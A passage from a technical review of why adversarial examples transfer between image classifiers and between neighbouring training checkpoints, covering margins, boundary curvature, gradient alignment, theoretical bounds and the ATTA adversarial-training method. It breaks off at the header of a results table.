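because a margin of $-d$ plus something smaller than $d$ is still negative. In the example, the step of 1.02 has a depth of 0.10 on A, and B's margin is 0.26 higher there, so the attack fails on B. At 1.10 the depth is 0.50 and B's margin is still only 0.26 higher, so it succeeds. C's margin is about 1.2 higher than A's along this stretch, and only the step of 1.30, with a depth of 1.50, overcomes that.

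The condition also bounds how often transfer fails. If every example in a set has a depth of at least $d$, and the two margins differ by $D$ on average over those examples, then at most a fraction $D/d$ of them fail to transfer. With $D = 0.2$ and $d = 1$, at least 80% transfer. The average must be taken over the attacked inputs, not ordinary ones.

An attack can transfer without meeting the condition, because a target with a lower margin than the source is even easier to fool. Transfer can therefore depend on which model is the source. For example, the shortest attack on A fools only A, but the shortest attack on C fools all three models. The attack on C has length 1.2 and runs along $-(0.8, 0.6)$, crossing A's boundary at 1.04 and B's at 1.08 before it reaches C's.

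Attack methods differ in the depth they aim for. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label from attacks that raise the loss as far as the budget allows. DeepFool is of the first kind. It stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves $d$ close to zero. PGD and the fast gradient sign method are of the second kind. An attack by Carlini and Wagner has a setting, $\kappa$, that controls how confidently the source model must be wrong, which amounts to choosing $d$. Alam and colleagues note that these formulations have the same solutions when their settings match. If so, the depth an attacker chooses should matter more for transfer than the choice of method.

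Katzir and Elovici tested examples with almost no depth, using a variant of HopSkipJump, an attack that moves along the source's boundary and ends very close to it. From each of 1,000 MNIST images, they made 100 adversarial examples on one network, then tried them on 100 other networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of these targets. With VGG-19 networks and 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average was 36%.

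The paper puts the usual transfer rate in earlier studies at around 30–70%, so the lower rate on MNIST is what one would expect of minimal adversarial examples. This doesn't prove that the rate was lower because the examples were minimal, since the paper didn't move the same examples further past the decision boundary and test them again. Other differences between the studies could also have lowered the rate.

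The results depended heavily on the image. On MNIST, transfer rates for examples made from the same image had a typical standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.18 over all examples. The results also depended on the source model. On CIFAR-10, Katzir and Elovici repeated the attack with identical settings on a second source model that differed only in its random start. In about 80% of the pairs of matching examples, both transferred or both failed. Most of this agreement came from examples that fooled no target, and without those, agreement fell to 27%.

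Similarity of model type did not predict transfer either. The MNIST examples fooled 74% of a set of random forests, which are classifiers built from many decision trees, but only 8% of the networks built exactly like the source. The forests may have been easier to fool with any small change.

Katzir and Elovici propose that whether an adversarial example transfers depends only on where the models' decision boundaries lie relative to the original and attacked inputs. This is correct, but it nearly restates what transfer means. It holds for any two classifiers, whether they share all their adversarial examples or none, and it doesn't explain why two models' boundaries should lie near each other, or how near.

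Katzir and Elovici argue that training data, the learning algorithm and luck determine the decision boundary. Where training images are sparse, they argue, training hardly corrects the random initial weights, so the boundary stays where those weights put it. Two checkpoints of the same run share the data, the algorithm and the random start, so by this reasoning their boundaries should lie closer together than those of any pair in the experiments. But Katzir and Elovici didn't test checkpoints, and their account doesn't predict how far a boundary moves in an epoch. Estimating that distance requires the change in the margin and the slope.

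### When the margin curves

The shift formula assumes that the margin keeps falling at the same rate beyond the boundary. Suppose instead that at a distance $t$ past the boundary, the source's margin is $-5t+10t^2$. It starts with the same slope as A's, but it flattens out, reaches its lowest value of −0.625 at $t=0.25$ and climbs back to zero at $t=0.5$. If the target's margin is higher by $\Delta m$ all along this path, the target's boundary lies at

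$$t=\frac{5-\sqrt{25-40\,\Delta m}}{20}$$

For $\Delta m=0.1$, this gives 0.021 and the shift formula gives 0.020. The two values are 0.059 and 0.052 for $\Delta m=0.26$, and 0.20 and 0.12 for $\Delta m=0.6$. For $\Delta m=0.7$ there is no solution because the target's margin never reaches zero on this path, so no attack along it can succeed.

Past $t=0.25$, moving the input further reduces the margin by which the source misclassifies it, and past $t=0.5$ the source classifies it correctly again. An attack that goes "well past the boundary" therefore needs a large margin, which a larger change to the input doesn't always produce.

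In this example, the margin's second derivative is 20 and its slope at the boundary is 5, a ratio of 4. The shift formula is accurate as long as this ratio times the predicted shift is well below one half, the value at which the crossing disappears. A steep margin therefore tolerates more curvature than a flat one. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) similarly warns that a small gradient at the original image can make a model look robust even though, if the curvature is large, the gradient soon grows and a slightly larger perturbation fools the model. The relevant curvature is that of the margin. According to *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020), the individual scores can curve a lot as long as they curve together.

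Xu and colleagues discuss two ways their formula can break down. As the boundary moves, the nearest boundary point may jump to a different place. The formula still describes the old point correctly, but that point is no longer the nearest. A piece of the boundary can also vanish, as it does in the example when $\Delta m$ passes 0.625. Just before it vanishes, the slope at the crossing approaches zero and the boundary's speed goes to infinity.

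### Distances and curvature in trained networks

How much room an attack has depends on how far away the decision boundary is. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured this distance for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They compared a normally trained network with an adversarially trained one for each of two architectures, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions.

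The table gives the percentage accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks when the attacker moves an input up to a given Euclidean distance along the first or the tenth of these directions.

| Length | Normal, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Normal, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25 | 90.83 | 95.25 | 90.83 |
| 0.1 | 51.43 | 86.29 | 83.82 | 90.83 |
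| 0.25 | 1.91 | 79.93 | 10.48 | 90.83 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 65.4 | 0 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 36.33 | 0 | 73.57 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.72 | 0 | 17.26 |

For the normal network, the nearest boundary was typically about 0.1 away. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, shifts each number by about half a brightness step. For the adversarially trained network, the typical distance was between 0.5 and 1.

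The usual per-pixel budget of 0.031 allows perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.7. Against a normally trained network, an attack that uses the whole budget can move an input many times the distance to the boundary, so a modest shift between checkpoints is unlikely to make the attack fail. An adversarially trained network leaves the attacker much less room, which matters for Zheng and colleagues because they reuse adversarial examples between checkpoints of such networks. However, distance is only a rough guide to depth, since the margin may flatten out along the way.

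The boundary was also close in many directions. Even in the tenth direction, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduced the normal network's accuracy to about 10%. Distances grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and were mostly similar in between. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or sit on sharp spikes of the boundary. A broad nearby boundary makes transfer between checkpoints more plausible than thin spikes would, because a slight sideways shift in the boundary could take an adversarial example off its spike.

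Paiton and colleagues also measured the boundary's bending separately in each direction along it, at ten boundary points for each of 50 images. For this part they trained versions of their networks with a smooth activation function, since a ReLU network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) instead defines a single curvature for the whole boundary, based on the largest ball that fits against one side of it at each point. The curvature is one divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls, so a radius of 0.5 gives a curvature of 2.

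Every boundary point examined bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In the normal network, the boundary near an image bent away from it on average. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and had a larger effect than the architecture. The boundary bent more in the directions that adversarial perturbations use than in random ones, so a flat approximation is least reliable in those directions. These measurements concern bending along the boundary, but the failure in the worked example came from the margin flattening out across it, so they don't show how often the shift formula fails.

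*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on robustness, already held that adversarial training flattens the boundary. Paiton and colleagues argue that some earlier curvature formulas were wrong. They tested two on spheres, whose curvature is known. For a sphere of radius 10 in ten dimensions, every curvature should be 0.1. The formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was off by about 150,000 on average, and the one from Poole and co-authors (2016) was off by 0.01.

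One extra zero among ten otherwise correct values would produce exactly the second error, so the formula behind it may be nearly right. The thesis version is the same except that it omits a normalisation of the gradient. Paiton and colleagues concede that the values in the earlier studies may have been correct for the cases studied, and their own new measurements support the older conclusion anyway.

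They used only one random start per CIFAR-10 network. On MNIST they compared five starts and found that the distances varied less between starts than between images. Similar distances don't mean the boundaries coincide, because two boundaries can both lie 0.1 from an image in different directions.

### The boundary during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the distance to the decision boundary across training epochs. They estimated it with DeepFool, which uses the same ratio as the shift formula. At each step, DeepFool divides the gap between two classes' outputs by the length of the gap's gradient with respect to the input and moves the image by that distance, until the label changes. The estimate is an upper bound on the true distance because DeepFool may miss a nearer part of the boundary.

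A convolutional network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and the distance to its decision boundary was measured for 1,000 training and 1,000 test images after every epoch. The average distance was very small before training and jumped after the first epoch. It then fell quickly for several epochs and more slowly after that, and was still falling late in training, when the error rates had almost stopped changing. A network can therefore give nearly the same answers on ordinary images from one epoch to the next while its boundary keeps moving.

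When Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each batch with PGD examples, the distance stayed much higher after the first epoch and fell only slightly, except on MNIST, where it rose a little. For images that the network misclassified, however, the boundary kept moving closer under both kinds of training, as one would expect if training corrects mistakes by pushing the boundary towards them.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports a different start for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The average distance dropped rapidly in the first few epochs, then fluctuated for many epochs without falling further. The datasets and networks differ, so it is hard to say which pattern is more typical. In both cases the largest changes came early, which fits the exception Zheng and colleagues made for the first epochs.

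The average distance can also change little while the boundary moves closer to some images and away from others. Xu and colleagues looked for this movement in single steps of adversarial training. They started from two partly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one with 85% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attack, and the other with 75% and 42%. They then ran one training step with PGD-10 on each network and computed the boundary's speed relative to the images in that batch.

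These networks use a replacement for batch normalisation, because batch normalisation makes the decision boundary during training differ from the one during testing. A single checkpoint with batch normalisation can therefore have two decision boundaries, and two models with identical parameters may have different boundaries if one runs in training mode and the other in test mode.

The boundary moved closer to 28.8% of the correctly classified images within the attack budget of it in the first network, and 29.4% in the second, although the step was meant to push it away from all of them. It moved away from most of the rest, so an attack that had stopped exactly at the nearest boundary point would have failed on roughly 70% of these images after a single step. We don't know how far past the boundary those attacks would have had to go to still succeed, because Xu and colleagues scaled the speeds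 so that the largest was 1 and didn't report how far the boundary moved.

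## Why one attack direction works on two similar models

Two models can agree on every ordinary image and still react to an attack in opposite ways. Function distance can miss this because it is usually averaged over ordinary images, and the attacker moves away from those images in the direction that reduces the source model's margin fastest.

For example, suppose that images have two pixels, and both pixels have the same brightness in every ordinary image. One model has the margin $2x_1$ and another has the margin $-x_1+3x_2$. Both margins equal $2x_1$ on ordinary images, so the function distance is zero. But the input gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 3). An attacker who darkens the first pixel by 0.1 lowers the first model's margin by 0.2 and raises the second model's margin by 0.1.

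In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem that would close this gap if its condition held. Suppose that each of two classifiers misclassifies at most a share $e$ of ordinary images, and that the attack changes the probability of any event by at most $\rho$. Then the classifiers disagree on at most a share $2e+\rho$ of the attacked images. But a successful attack raises the probability that the source misclassifies an image from at most $e$ to nearly 1, so $\rho$ must be at least about $1-e$. The bound is then at least about $1+e$, which allows the classifiers to disagree on every attacked image.

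Two models with similar parameters and nearly equal outputs can still have very different gradients. For example, the function $\mathrm{relu}(10x-10)$ equals 0.001 at $x=1.0001$ and has a slope of 10 there. If training changes the −10 to −10.01, the output falls by only 0.001, but the slope falls from 10 to 0. A network combines many such units, so its gradient probably changes more gradually than a single unit's.

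### The first-order account

If $\delta$ is the perturbation that the attacker made on the source, the target's margin at the attacked image is, to first order,

$$m(x+\delta;\theta_T)\approx m(x;\theta_T)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x m(x;\theta_T)$$

The source model affects this formula only through the perturbation $\delta$. The attack transfers if the drop in the target's margin, $-\delta\cdot\nabla_x m(x;\theta_T)$, is larger than the original margin, $m(x;\theta_T)$.

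The fast gradient sign method, applied to the margin, moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of the source's gradient $g_S$. Writing $g_T$ for the target's gradient, the drop in the target's margin is then

$$\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{S,i})\,g_{T,i}$$

A pixel adds to the drop if the two gradients have the same sign there and subtracts from it if they don't. The size of this effect depends on the size of the target's gradient at that pixel, so a difference in sign weakens the attack only slightly where the target's gradient is small.

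### A calculation with 3,072 pixel values

Suppose a linear model A for CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each either 0.1 or −0.1. With a budget of 8/255, the attack lowers A's margin by $3072\times0.1\times8/255$, or about 9.6.

Suppose that each weight of model B differs from A's by 0.01. Each difference changes the drop by about 0.0003. If the differences have random signs, most of them cancel, and the total change is typically $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times that amount, or 0.02. If every difference reduces the drop, the total reduction is 0.96.

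| How B's weights differ from A's | Parameter distance | Drop in B's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 9.64 |
| By 0.01, with random signs | 0.55 | 9.64 ± 0.02 |
| By 0.01, all opposing the attack | 0.55 | 8.67 |
| By 0.1, with random signs | 5.5 | 9.64 ± 0.17 |

In the last row, about half of B's weights are zero and the rest are double A's. B is therefore as far from A as A is from the zero vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is only 0.71. The attack still lowers B's margin by about as much as A's because the doubled weights make up for the zeroed ones.

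Small differences between two models' parameters therefore rarely add up to weaken an attack that is unrelated to them. Random differences affect the starting margin more than the drop. If every pixel has a brightness of 0.5, random differences of 0.01 typically change B's margin on the original image by 0.28, which is about 16 times as much as they change the drop but still small compared with 9.6.

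The differences in a real network may not be independent, since neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. If the differences came in groups of 16 that all helped or all opposed the attack, their typical effect on the drop would be four times as large, about 0.07.

Adversarial training is an exception because it updates the model on the attacked images. Suppose we train a linear classifier on two classes with a logistic loss. A training step on an attacked image from the positive class adds $c(x+\delta)$ to the weights $w$, where $c$ is a positive number that grows with the learning rate and the model's error on that image. Since $\delta=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the $c\delta$ term shrinks every weight by $c\varepsilon$.

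For an image from the other class, the attack and the training step both change sign, so the perturbation again shrinks every weight. The perturbations' contributions therefore add up across the two classes, while those of the images themselves partly cancel. Once the values of $c$ sum to 0.32, the perturbations have shrunk every weight by 0.01 and reduced the drop by 0.96, which is the worst case in the table.

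Two checkpoints from adversarial training can therefore be as close together as two models that differ at random and still differ 55 times as much in how they respond to the attack. A deep network can also learn to resist the attack in a way that a linear model can't, by bending its boundary around the attacked images. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that one step of adversarial training moved the boundary away from most of the images near it. In the linear example, however, the attack loses only 0.96, a tenth of its effect, so most attacks would still succeed.

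### Gradient alignment, gradient size and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the first-order account into quantities that researchers can measure. They consider how much the target's loss rises under an attack made on the source. If the attack has Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ and follows the source's gradient, the rise is, to first order,

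$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,R\,S,\qquad R=\frac{\nabla_x\ell_S\cdot\nabla_x\ell_T}{\lVert\nabla_x\ell_S\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell_T\rVert},\qquad S=\lVert\nabla_x\ell_T\rVert$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients. $S$ is the size of the target's input gradient. An attack made directly on the target has $R=1$ and raises the loss by $\varepsilon S$, the largest possible increase, so $R$ is the fraction of that increase that a transferred attack achieves. With $R=0.7$, a transferred attack has to be about 1.4 times as long as a direct one to raise the loss by the same amount.

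Swapping source and target leaves $R$ unchanged but can change $S$, which is one reason transfer can work better in one direction than the other.

They also define the variability $V$ of the source's loss as the variance of the loss at a given image when the source is retrained on different samples from the same distribution. If this variance is high, the source's loss has peaks that depend on the particular training sample. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may not raise the target's loss if the target has no peak there.

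The choice of loss affects $S$. Demontis and colleagues use the negative of the correct class's score, so their gradient doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Most networks train on the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the correct class. With two classes and a margin of 10, this gradient is only about 0.00005 times the gradient of the margin. A confident network can therefore look almost immune to attack when $S$ is measured with cross-entropy, even if its margin changes steeply with the input. The alignment is unaffected, because scaling a gradient doesn't change its direction.

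To test these ideas, they trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Each target learned from 5,900 images and each source from a separate 5,900. They trained two versions with each learning algorithm, one with weak regularisation and one with strong. Regularisation penalises large weights, which makes the model smoother. The table gives their results for linear support vector machines, which place a flat boundary as far as possible from the training examples. Source and target have the same level of regularisation.

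| | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Target's error on ordinary images | 3% | 2% |
| Gradient alignment of source and target | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Target's error, direct attack of length 1 | 96% | 19% |
| Target's error, transferred attack of length 1 | 9% | 14% |
| Target's error, direct attack of length 2 | 100% | 79% |
| Target's error, transferred attack of length 2 | 27% | 70% |

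The weakly regularised models resemble the two-pixel example. Each misclassifies 3% of ordinary images, so source and target can disagree on at most about 6% of them, but their weight vectors are almost perpendicular. An attack that sharply lowers the source model's accuracy has little effect on the target. With strong regularisation, direct attacks work less well because the gradients are smaller, but most of their effect transfers to the target.

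Neural networks with two hidden layers lay between these extremes. The alignment was 0.65 between two weakly regularised networks and 0.80 between two strongly regularised ones. A weakly regularised target misclassified 67% of the images under attacks of length 2 made on a strongly regularised network, and 60% under attacks made on another weakly regularised network. The smoother network was therefore the better source, although the other one had been trained in the same way as the target.

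Across all pairs of models that could be compared, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to direct error for attacks of length 1. Its correlation with the similarity of the perturbations made on the two models was even higher, at 0.99. The second correlation is less informative than it looks, because an attack on a linear model follows the model's gradient.

Attacks also transferred less well on average when the source model's loss was more variable. At length 2, attacks made on the weakly regularised support vector machine caused an average error of 22% across all targets, compared with 69% for attacks made on the strongly regularised one. The main findings also held in a second test on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a program to make it look harmless.

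In these results, gradient alignment is a much better guide to transfer than agreement on ordinary images. However, Demontis and colleagues tested small models on problems with only two classes, and always trained source and target separately. Neighbouring checkpoints have far more in common, so their gradients are probably better aligned, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Attacks that take many steps

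Under PGD, the target's margin changes by roughly the sum of each step's inner product with the target's gradient at that point. Even if the two models' gradients are similar at the original image, they may differ further along the path, where the attack follows details of the source that the target lacks.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much this can matter between different architectures. They generated attacks on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other networks, including ViT, an image classifier built from the attention layers used in language models. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

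| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum and averaging | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the source but lowered it on both targets. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the gradients from earlier steps, raised the success rate on both targets above the one-step rate. The attack in the last row also uses the average gradient over random points near the current image. This more than doubled the success rate on ViT compared with momentum alone, although all three ten-step attacks had almost the same success rate on the source.

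Averaging probably helps because it removes gradient details specific to the source model, much as strong regularisation did for Demontis and colleagues. Success rates alone can't confirm that better alignment caused the improvement. Neighbouring checkpoints probably share many of these details, so taking more steps should reduce transfer less between them than between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

Someone who can't compute the target's gradients can't measure alignment. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) cites the three factors from Demontis and colleagues, but proposes choosing source models for security tests by centred kernel alignment. This score, between 0 and 1, measures how similarly two networks' internal activations relate the same inputs to one another. Testers would use at least one source that scores above roughly 0.55 against the target and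 at least one that scores below roughly 0.35.

They present this as a framework and report no experiments of their own. Their score also has the same weakness as function distance if the inputs are ordinary images. The outputs of the two models in the two-pixel example would score as identical, even though an attack on one model helps the other.

### What the bounds guarantee

Yang and colleagues went beyond the first-order approximation and proved lower and upper bounds on the probability of transfer. An example counts as transferring if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the attacked one. The bounds rest on these assumptions:

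- Both models are $\beta$-smooth, which means that the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, for every input and label.
- The perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most $\varepsilon$.
- The attack fails on the source with probability at most $\alpha$.

The lower bound for the probability $P$ that an attack transfers is

$$P\ge(1-\alpha)-(e_S+e_T)-\frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha)-c_S(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_T}-\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon-c_T}\sqrt{2-2s_{\min}}$$

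Here $e_S$ and $e_T$ are the two models' error rates on ordinary images, and $s_{\min}$ is the lowest gradient alignment over all inputs and labels. The square root is the distance between two gradients of length 1 with that alignment, so it is zero if they point in the same direction.

The terms $c_S$ and $c_T$ describe how far an attack has to move an image. For each image, this distance is the rise in loss needed to change the label, divided by the length of the gradient. $c_S$ is the smallest such distance on the source model, and $c_T$ is the largest on the target model. An allowance for curvature of $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, also divided by the length of the gradient, lowers $c_S$ and raises $c_T$.

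Suppose that neither model makes errors on ordinary images and that the attack always fools the source, with $c_S=0.8\varepsilon$ and $c_T=0.5\varepsilon$. With perfectly aligned gradients, the bound guarantees that at least 60% of the attacks transfer. At an alignment of 0.98, it guarantees only 20%, and below about 0.955 it gives no guarantee.

Even this example favors the bound, because it assumes that every image is further from the source's boundary than any image is from the target's. If source and target are the same model, $c_S$ can't be larger than $c_T$, so the bound is never above zero and can't guarantee that an attack transfers from a model to an exact copy. The bound's constant term is never positive for identical models, although Yang and colleagues describe the bound as a positive constant minus a term that shrinks as alignment improves.

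For the upper bound, they also assume that no loss gradient is longer than $B$:

$$P\le\frac{\xi_S+\xi_T}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+s_{\max})/2}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the two models' average losses on ordinary images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss of either model for a wrong label on an ordinary image, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest gradient alignment at any input and label. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive, so it applies only to weak attacks.

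Alignment has little influence on this bound except in a narrow range of attack strengths. The factor in brackets is 1.71 for perpendicular gradients and 2 for parallel ones. Suppose the average losses add up to 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 3 and curvature is negligible. If $\varepsilon B$ is 1, at most 7.7% of the attacks transfer with perpendicular gradients and at most 10% with parallel ones. If $\varepsilon B$ is 1.45, these limits rise to 19% and 100%. Above about 1.76, the bound applies to neither case.

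The bound is so loose because it covers every attack that fools the source, including attacks designed to fool both models at once. If the two models' gradients are perpendicular, a step midway between them has 71% of the maximum effect on each model, but an attack that follows only the source's gradient has no first-order effect on the target.

Both bounds would be hard to apply to a real network because they depend on the most extreme alignment anywhere in the input space, whereas researchers measure averages over a sample of images. The gradient of a relu network also jumps at some points, so strictly speaking the network isn't $\beta$-smooth for any $\beta$. The theorems are more useful for showing why smoothness matters. In a model that curves strongly, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the gradient where the attack ends, so even two models with perpendicular gradients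 at every training image may share adversarial examples nearby.

### Training models to have different gradients

Yang and colleagues tested this idea on ensembles, groups of networks that make a joint prediction. They trained one ensemble only to have perpendicular gradients, a second also to have short gradients at the training images, and a third to have short gradients throughout a small region around each image. On CIFAR-10, under a 50-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, the first ensemble classified 0% of the images correctly, the second 15.7% and the third 50.5%.

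This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness, because shorter gradients make each network harder to fool, and an attacker who sees the whole ensemble can look for a direction that works on all its members. Attacks on single members provide more direct evidence. They still transferred well to the other members of an ensemble trained with GAL, an earlier method that also makes the gradients dissimilar but doesn't promote smoothness.

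*Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) treats gradient alignment as more important. The researchers trained models to have dissimilar gradients and argued that alignment alone is a significant cause of transfer. Both views can be right, since alignment can be a significant cause without being the only one. The protection a model gets from dissimilar gradients at the training images probably depends on how quickly those gradients change direction near the images.

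Yang and colleagues also compared their method with DVERGE, an earlier method that trains each member of an ensemble on adversarial inputs made against the other members. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.02, DVERGE kept 63.8% accuracy under a one-step attack, while their method kept 44.2%. Under 50-step PGD, their method did better, with 15.1% accuracy compared with 10.5% for DVERGE.

They suggest that DVERGE mainly protects the gradient direction, because it is essentially a form of adversarial training. If adversarial training has the same effect between two checkpoints, a perturbation made on the earlier checkpoint could lose much of its strength on the later one, even though a new attack there would still succeed.

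## Transfer between neighbouring epochs and its use in adversarial training

To measure how much strength a perturbation keeps from one epoch to the next, Zheng and colleagues adversarially trained a model T with PGD-10 and saved the checkpoints from the three epochs before it, T1, T2 and T3, with T3 immediately before T. They also trained three models, S1, S2 and S3, in the same way but from different random seeds. They attacked each of these six models with PGD-20 and tested the adversarial examples on T, using both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

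They scored each source model on two measures. Error rate transferability compares how many of the examples the source and target models misclassify, and loss transferability compares the loss the examples cause on each. The three earlier checkpoints scored above 0.93 on both measures for both datasets, and the separately trained models scored lower.

The paper describes both scores as the source's value divided by the target's, so a higher score would mean worse transfer. If the source misclassified 500 of 1,000 examples and the target misclassified 475, the score would be 1.05, and it would rise if the target misclassified fewer. But Zheng and colleagues treat higher scores as better, so they presumably divided the target's value by the source's, which gives 0.95.

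Even then, the score isn't a transfer rate, because the target T also misclassifies some images without any attack. The CIFAR-10 network they trained with PGD-10 misclassified 12.5% of ordinary images and 52.9% of images under a PGD-20 attack. If T had similar error rates, perturbations that had no effect on it would still score about 0.24. Correcting for these errors matters little near the top of the scale, where a score of 0.93 would mean the perturbations kept about 91% of their effect.

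The comparison with S1, S2 and S3 shows that neighbouring checkpoints share more adversarial examples than separately trained models do, but it does not show that the closeness of their parameters is the cause. Zheng and colleagues did not measure the parameter distance. The earlier checkpoints also had the same random initialisation as T and had learned from the same batches in the same order, and either of these could have made their input gradients similar to T's.

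If transfer depends on closeness, T3 should transfer best and T1 worst, but three consecutive epochs probably cover too small a range of distances to test this. Zheng and colleagues also don't say which epoch T came from. If it came from the end of training, when the learning rate was lowest, all four checkpoints would have been unusually close together.

### How to isolate parameter distance

A better test would vary the distance in parameter space and keep everything else as similar as possible. A researcher could take one checkpoint C and adversarially train several copies of it for one more epoch, on the same batches in the same order, at learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1. The different learning rates would leave the copies at different distances from C. If the explanation is right, adversarial examples made on C should fool the nearby copies more often than the distant ones.

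A copy trained at a higher learning rate has also learned more, so a lower transfer rate could have another cause. The experiment therefore needs other kinds of models at the same distances from C:

- C plus random noise, with as much noise in each layer as training moved that layer's weights
- a copy trained on ordinary images instead of attacked ones
- a copy trained on attacked images from different batches

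If distance alone determined transfer, the adversarial examples would fool all models at the same distance equally often. This seems unlikely because only adversarial training moves the parameters specifically to resist the attack. The researcher should also measure the depth of each attack on C and how much each model's margin differs from C's on the attacked images.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tested networks whose weights were a running average of recent training weights. These networks classified images no better than chance until Pan recomputed their batch normalisation statistics. If the network uses batch normalisation, a researcher who adds noise to C would also have to recompute these statistics, or the effect of stale statistics could be mistaken for an effect of distance.

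### Building up an attack over many epochs

Zheng and colleagues reasoned that if perturbations keep their strength, an attack could build up over several epochs. To test this, they took the saved models from the last *m* epochs of an ordinary adversarial training run. They attacked the oldest model with *k* steps, carried the perturbation over to the next model for another *k* steps, and so on until the final model. They then measured the resulting examples' loss on that model.

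On MNIST, taking one step per model over 40 epochs produced as high a loss as PGD-35 on the final model alone. On CIFAR-10, one step per model over 10 epochs matched PGD-12.

The accumulated attacks took 40 steps in total on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so a step on an older checkpoint was about as effective as a step on the final model. The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence for this because PGD-10 and PGD-12 probably cause almost the same loss there. At the step size of 0.007 that Zheng and colleagues used for most of their CIFAR-10 training, a pixel can reach the edge of the budget in five steps. On MNIST, where the step size is 0.01 and the budget is 0.3, it needs 30.

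This is evidence of transfer over more than three epochs, but it doesn't show that a perturbation from 39 epochs earlier would work on its own, because the later steps could have corrected the earlier ones.

Accumulation saves time in adversarial training without reducing the total number of steps, because previous epochs have already computed most of them and each new epoch only has to add one. However, the models in this experiment had trained on freshly made adversarial examples. Perturbations could lose strength faster if a model trains on the same ones it later reuses.

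### The ATTA algorithm

Zheng and colleagues turned accumulation into a training method called ATTA, short for Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial examples. ATTA-*k* takes *k* attack steps per image in each epoch. On CIFAR-10 it works like this:

1. Add a border of four pixels to every side of each training image, and keep a working copy of the image to store its perturbation.
2. In each epoch, choose a random crop and decide at random whether to mirror the image. Apply the same changes to the original and to the working copy.
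3. Starting from the working copy, take *k* PGD steps on the current model, keeping the result within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
4. Update the model's parameters on the attacked image.
5. Undo the crop and the mirroring, and store the new perturbation in the working copy.
6. Every ten epochs, discard the stored perturbation and start again from the original image plus a little random noise.

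Zheng and colleagues keep the perturbation lined up with the image by undoing the crop and the mirroring, which they call inverse data augmentation. A 40 × 40 image has 81 possible 32 × 32 crops, and mirroring doubles this to 162 versions. Without the inverse step, a perturbation would line up with the image in the next epoch only about once in 162 times.

This fixes the last step of the explanation, which infers transfer from the closeness of the decision boundaries. Even if two checkpoints had exactly the same boundary, a perturbation made for one crop of an image might not move a different crop across it.

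The periodic reset is meant to address the first link, from close parameters to close outputs. It discards the perturbations from the unstable early epochs instead of making them transfer. Zheng and colleagues never tested ATTA without the reset on CIFAR-10, and they didn't use it on MNIST. It may not matter much on CIFAR-10 either, because ATTA-1 moves each pixel by 0.015 per epoch there, so five epochs are enough to move a pixel from one edge of the perturbation budget to the other.

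Zheng and colleagues also changed the attack when they combined ATTA with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on the original and attacked images. The usual TRADES attack is designed to make these predictions differ, so its objective changes whenever the model does. They instead attacked the correct label, which stays the same in every epoch. This raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 52.08% to 54.50%.

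### The original results

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a large network, WRN-34-10.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time |
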